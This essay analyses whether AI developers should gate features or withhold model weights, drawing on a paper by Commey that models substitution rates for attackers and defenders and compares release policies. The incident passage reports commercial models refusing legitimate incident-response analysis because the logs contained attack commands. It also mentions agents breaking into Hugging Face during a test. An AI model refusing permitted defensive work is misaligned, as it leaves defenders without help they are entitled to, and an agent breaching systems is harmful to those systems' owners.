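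Commey assumes that the time well-resourced attackers or defenders take to find an adequate substitute follows an exponential distribution, so their chance of finding one in the next month does not depend on how long they have already waited. At a rate of *λ* per year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At these rates, withholding the model gives the attackers more time with the capability than the defenders get. This holds whenever the attackers' rate is higher, and reverses when it is lower.

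Under the same assumption, a group's chance of still being without the capability after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). The higher this chance, the more an immediate release would have increased the group's access. With Commey's rates, the chance after one year is 39% for well-resourced attackers, 50% for defenders, and close to 100% for opportunistic attackers, who hardly look for substitutes. A restriction therefore holds back the least determined attackers most, and it holds back defenders more than it does the most capable attackers.

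Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything. The paper compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model under controlled access | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

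These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on how wide a range of assumptions is used. Controlled access won in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It did best when casual misuse was severe and skilled attackers were slow to find substitutes.

Early access for defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

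*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline figures (*μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95), a one-year head start works about 70% of the time and a two-month head start about 32%. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and a longer one barely helps.

All of these rates are invented, and the model treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. It also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but a new downloadable AI model can reach everyone on the same day. The attackers' advantage then comes mostly from being quicker to use it. A feature gate should also hinder defenders less than withholding a whole model does, because they keep everything else and can apply for the withheld feature.

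But that application may come too late. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company's responders had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse. Commey recounts that they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The responders completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The model behind the attack had been running with reduced safeguards, so in this incident the safeguards hindered the defenders more than the attacker. ORF Middle East argues more generally that lists of approved organisations "cannot anticipate who will be attacked next". Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, or a self-hosted model that they have checked in advance, and either would be a sensible addition to vetted access.

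### The case for gating

Gates work best against people who won't look very hard for a way round them. Undressing sites existed long before Grok's image editor, yet requests surged when the feature became free, easy and visible on a network that people already used. Many of those users had evidently not bothered with the specialist sites. Grok's public output also fell sharply after xAI restricted the feature. So *A* in the formula isn't fixed, because an easy feature creates some of its own misuse, which a gate can remove.

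Default settings also help, because a safeguard that an expert can remove from a downloaded model may still deter casual misuse. In Commey's model, removable safeguards are worth having when the misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they hinder. The baseline figure, that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, is assumed rather than measured.

A sceptic can object that withholding a feature won't stop casual users if skilled people help them. On the 4chan board, someone with no technical ability can ask a producer to make the images, and the producer doesn't need a hosted product. This is a serious objection for fake sexual images. It is weaker for features that people misuse on impulse, since posting a request on a forum and waiting takes more commitment than typing a reply under someone's photograph.

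A restriction also gives defenders time to repair software. If nobody installs the fixes, though, the delay only postpones the attacks.

### The case against it

The best evidence against withholding features is that determined people get what they want elsewhere. The refusal in the Takaichi case didn't stop the campaign, and another company that requires only a ticked box could undo OpenAI's caution over voices. A careful company may also lose customers to a less careful one, and O'Brien and colleagues warned in *Deployment corrections* that firms that put safety first could be outpaced in this way. If so, withholding a feature loses the company business and does little to protect the public.

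That argument is persuasive about one company acting alone but much less so as a reason for no company to act, because each company's safeguard becomes more useful as others adopt their own. If all six companies in the Consumer Reports review had checked consent properly, fraudsters would have had to find and run a downloadable model, which some would not have managed. According to Claburn, the review's author accepts that open-source cloning tools complicate matters but still considers company safeguards worthwhile. Laws such as the EU's ban on sexualised deepfakes can push slower companies to add safeguards.

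Restrictions on a model's features can also give false reassurance. A bank that hears of strict consent checks at one voice company might keep using voice recognition to identify its customers, even though criminals can clone voices with other tools. A high refusal rate can likewise reassure a developer's own managers. Developers can avoid this by describing the restriction as a limit on one product.

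Strict restrictions may also leave a developer knowing less about its most determined users, because it can't see what people do once they switch to a model on their own computer. OpenAI would not have learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead if the user had not come back to have the report edited. This loss of visibility is a reason to combine refusals with monitoring, not a reason to help these users.

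On balance, the case for withholding a feature is good where misuse is impulsive or a delay of a few months matters, but weak where a patient person can get the same result from a website for a few cents.

### What developers know and don't publish

Developers could estimate several terms of the formula far better than outsiders can. Commey lists records that API providers should collect, including how people evade account bans, how concentrated abuse is among users, how often safeguards refuse legitimate incident work, and how many customers move to substitutes. For a single withheld feature, the useful figures would be these:

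| Term | What the developer can count | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Accounts that request the feature, before and after a change | People who don't try because they know about the gate |
| Share stopped | Accounts that never succeed, including after repeated tries | Successes that its monitoring misses |
| Substitution | Users who switch to another of its own products | Use of rivals and downloaded models |
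| Delay | Time from a user's first block to their first success | Time spent finding an outside tool |
| Lost legitimate use | Successful appeals and time spent waiting for approval | People who give up without complaining |

Companies publish only some of the evidence needed to judge whether withholding features reduces harm. OpenAI's threat reports describe individual accounts it has banned, but they don't show how many people tried the same thing and stopped. OpenAI (2025) reported in October finding no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, but this judgement covers only the cases it had found. Anthropic has published the share of Fable 5 sessions that triggered its safeguards, without separating attackers from legitimate users such as biology students.

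Some secrecy is reasonable. Detailed logs would expose users' private conversations, and a list of the requests that got through would help attackers. Monthly totals would do neither, though a company might still prefer not to publish them because large numbers would look bad.

xAI probably holds some of the most useful data, because it restricted Grok's image tool on X while the app and website stayed open. Its account records could show how many of the people who lost the feature on X carried on in the app, how many bought a subscription to get it back, and how many stopped.
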